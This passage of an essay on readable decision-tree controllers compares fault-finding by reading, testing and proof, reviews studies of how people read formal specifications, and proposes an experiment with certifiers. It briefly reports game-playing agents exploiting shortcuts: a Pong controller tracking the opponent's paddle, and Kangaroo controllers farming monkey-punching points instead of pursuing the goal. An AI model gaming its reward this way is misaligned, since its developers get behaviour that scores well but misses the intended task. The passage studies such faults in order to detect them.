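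This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal. The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of their controller and of ordinary neural networks trained on the screen images all fell to the level of random play. Maps of the networks' most important inputs had looked sensible, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

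After the researchers retrained the controller without the opponent among its inputs, it could play both versions of the game. Reading one controller had suggested a test that exposed the same weakness in other controllers that nobody could read.

Delfosse and colleagues also describe a fault that people can find without reading the controller. In the game Kangaroo, the player should climb to the top floor to rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so controllers tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. An extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo corrected this.

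The next table considers whether engineers could have found these faults in other ways.

| Fault | By testing | By proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the cruise-control model | Yes, if the tests use a real car or an independent simulator | Not by a proof that takes the model as correct |
| Two users get access at the same time | Probably, if the tests include the right order of requests | Yes, and a program did find the violation |
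| Address conflict remains | Yes, but even in the worst case it would take about 330 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it | Yes, and a program did find the violation |
| Pong controller follows the opponent | Only if someone hides the opponent or changes how it moves | Only if someone specifies that the opponent's position should not matter |
| Kangaroo controller punches monkeys | Yes, by counting completed levels | Yes, if someone specifies the rescue as the goal |

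Reading had the clearest advantage in cruise control and Pong. In both cases the controller did well by its developers' standards, and the fault lay in something they had taken for granted. A test could have revealed either fault, but only if someone had a reason to run it. In the two protocols, a program had already found the violation, and reading the tree helped the researchers explain how it came about.

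These cases show that reading can reveal faults, but not how often it does. Researchers have little reason to report a tree they read without noticing an error. The readers were also unusually well prepared, since they had developed the methods and were looking for examples of what the methods could do.

### Are engineers better readers?

Supporters of readable controllers can fairly object that certifiers are better prepared than members of the public playing a game for a few dollars. Certifiers have technical training, know the system, can spend weeks on a review and have software to help them.

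The evidence on training is mixed. In the first temporal-logic experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. In the follow-up, familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect, though few experts took part. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, even when wrong. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the review was accurate.

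Earlier studies of trained readers used Z, a formal language for describing software. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested whether people make the same logical errors in Z as in ordinary language. According to Siu and colleagues, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes did. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule that did not apply to it because the two shared terms. When a specification referred to real objects, they tended to rely on what they knew about those objects instead of on the specification. A vehicle engineer reading about gaps and speeds could easily do the same. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

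In a later study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a course on specification were right about the meaning of symbols in 89% of cases, about logical implications in 79%, and about incomplete operations in 63%. Even in this favourable setting, accuracy fell when the task required more than recalling definitions.

Siu and colleagues point out that formal-methods experts mostly practise writing rules, whereas a certifier has to find ways a rule can go wrong. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for such flaws for a living, including lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. A good certifier may have more in common with them than with the logician who wrote the specification.

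Tools may help more than training. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the STL Debugger, which lets engineers write a formula, look at examples of what it means and revise it if it isn't what they meant. The developers had backgrounds in logic and still found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations. Software by Ashok and colleagues can simulate a system controlled by a decision tree, so the reader sees which decisions lead to which behaviour.

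Hurley and colleagues propose going further and having a program search for borderline cases. For the invented specification above, it could show a trip in which the car crashes at step 25, making the problem obvious. But such a program could also find revealing cases for a neural network in a simulator. If reviewers find faults mainly by looking at well-chosen examples, the controller may not need to be readable. An experiment therefore has to measure the benefit of the tree separately from the benefit of the tools.

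### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would ask people who certify aircraft, vehicles or industrial machines to find faults planted in controllers from their own field. One group would receive a decision tree for each controller, another a test report, and a third both. All the groups would have the same amount of time, because a tree is worth reading only if the certifier could not have found more faults by spending that time on test results.

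Everyone would also receive the specification, a description of the model and the result of an automatic check against the specification. Otherwise the tree might appear useful only because it helped people find errors that a program finds in seconds. The test reports must be as good as those a competent manufacturer would submit, covering unusual situations and recorded traffic as well as average results. Their writers should not know which faults the researchers have planted.

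The faults should include errors in the specification and the model as well as in the controller. The following examples use the braking car.

| Planted fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The car holds at gap 2 and high speed | The automatic check, so this serves as a test of whether people read its results |
| Missing requirement | The car slows to its minimum speed and stays there | The tree, or the average gap in the test report |
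| Wrong model | The car ahead can brake harder than the model assumes | Recorded traffic, or a threshold in the tree that an engineer recognises as too low |
| Misleading signal | The car reacts to the brake lights ahead and ignores the gap | The tree, or a test with broken brake lights |
| None | The controller is sound | Nothing, so any reported fault is a false alarm |

A study of how well certifiers find faults must include some controllers without faults, because otherwise a certifier who rejected every controller would score perfectly. For each fault they reported, participants would have to say what could go wrong and how confident they were. The researchers could then distinguish real discoveries from lucky guesses and check whether confident reports were more often correct.

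Such an experiment would be demanding but feasible. Suppose certifiers find 40% of the faults with test reports and 60% with trees. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 94 independent judgments per group. If each certifier reviews eight faulty controllers, the judgments are not independent, because some people are better at finding faults than others. With a correlation of 0.2 within each person's judgments, each group would need about 29 certifiers, or 87 across three groups. Researchers could manage with fewer if every certifier used trees for some controllers and test reports for others.

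The trees should also vary in size, for example about 10, 50 and 500 tests. Comparing them would provide the first direct evidence for a limit on readable size, which working-memory research cannot supply. Some trees should use tests based on physics and others only simple thresholds, because the physics may have mattered more than the small size in the cruise-control case.

Regulators would learn most from comparing certifiers who have only test reports with certifiers who have both test reports and trees, because no sensible authority would accept a tree in place of testing. If certifiers with both found more missing requirements and misleading signals in the same time, without more false alarms, authorities would have a good reason to ask for readable controllers where small ones exist. If they found no more, manufacturers would do better to spend the money on more varied tests. If the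 trees made certifiers more confident but no more accurate, asking for them could make approval less safe.
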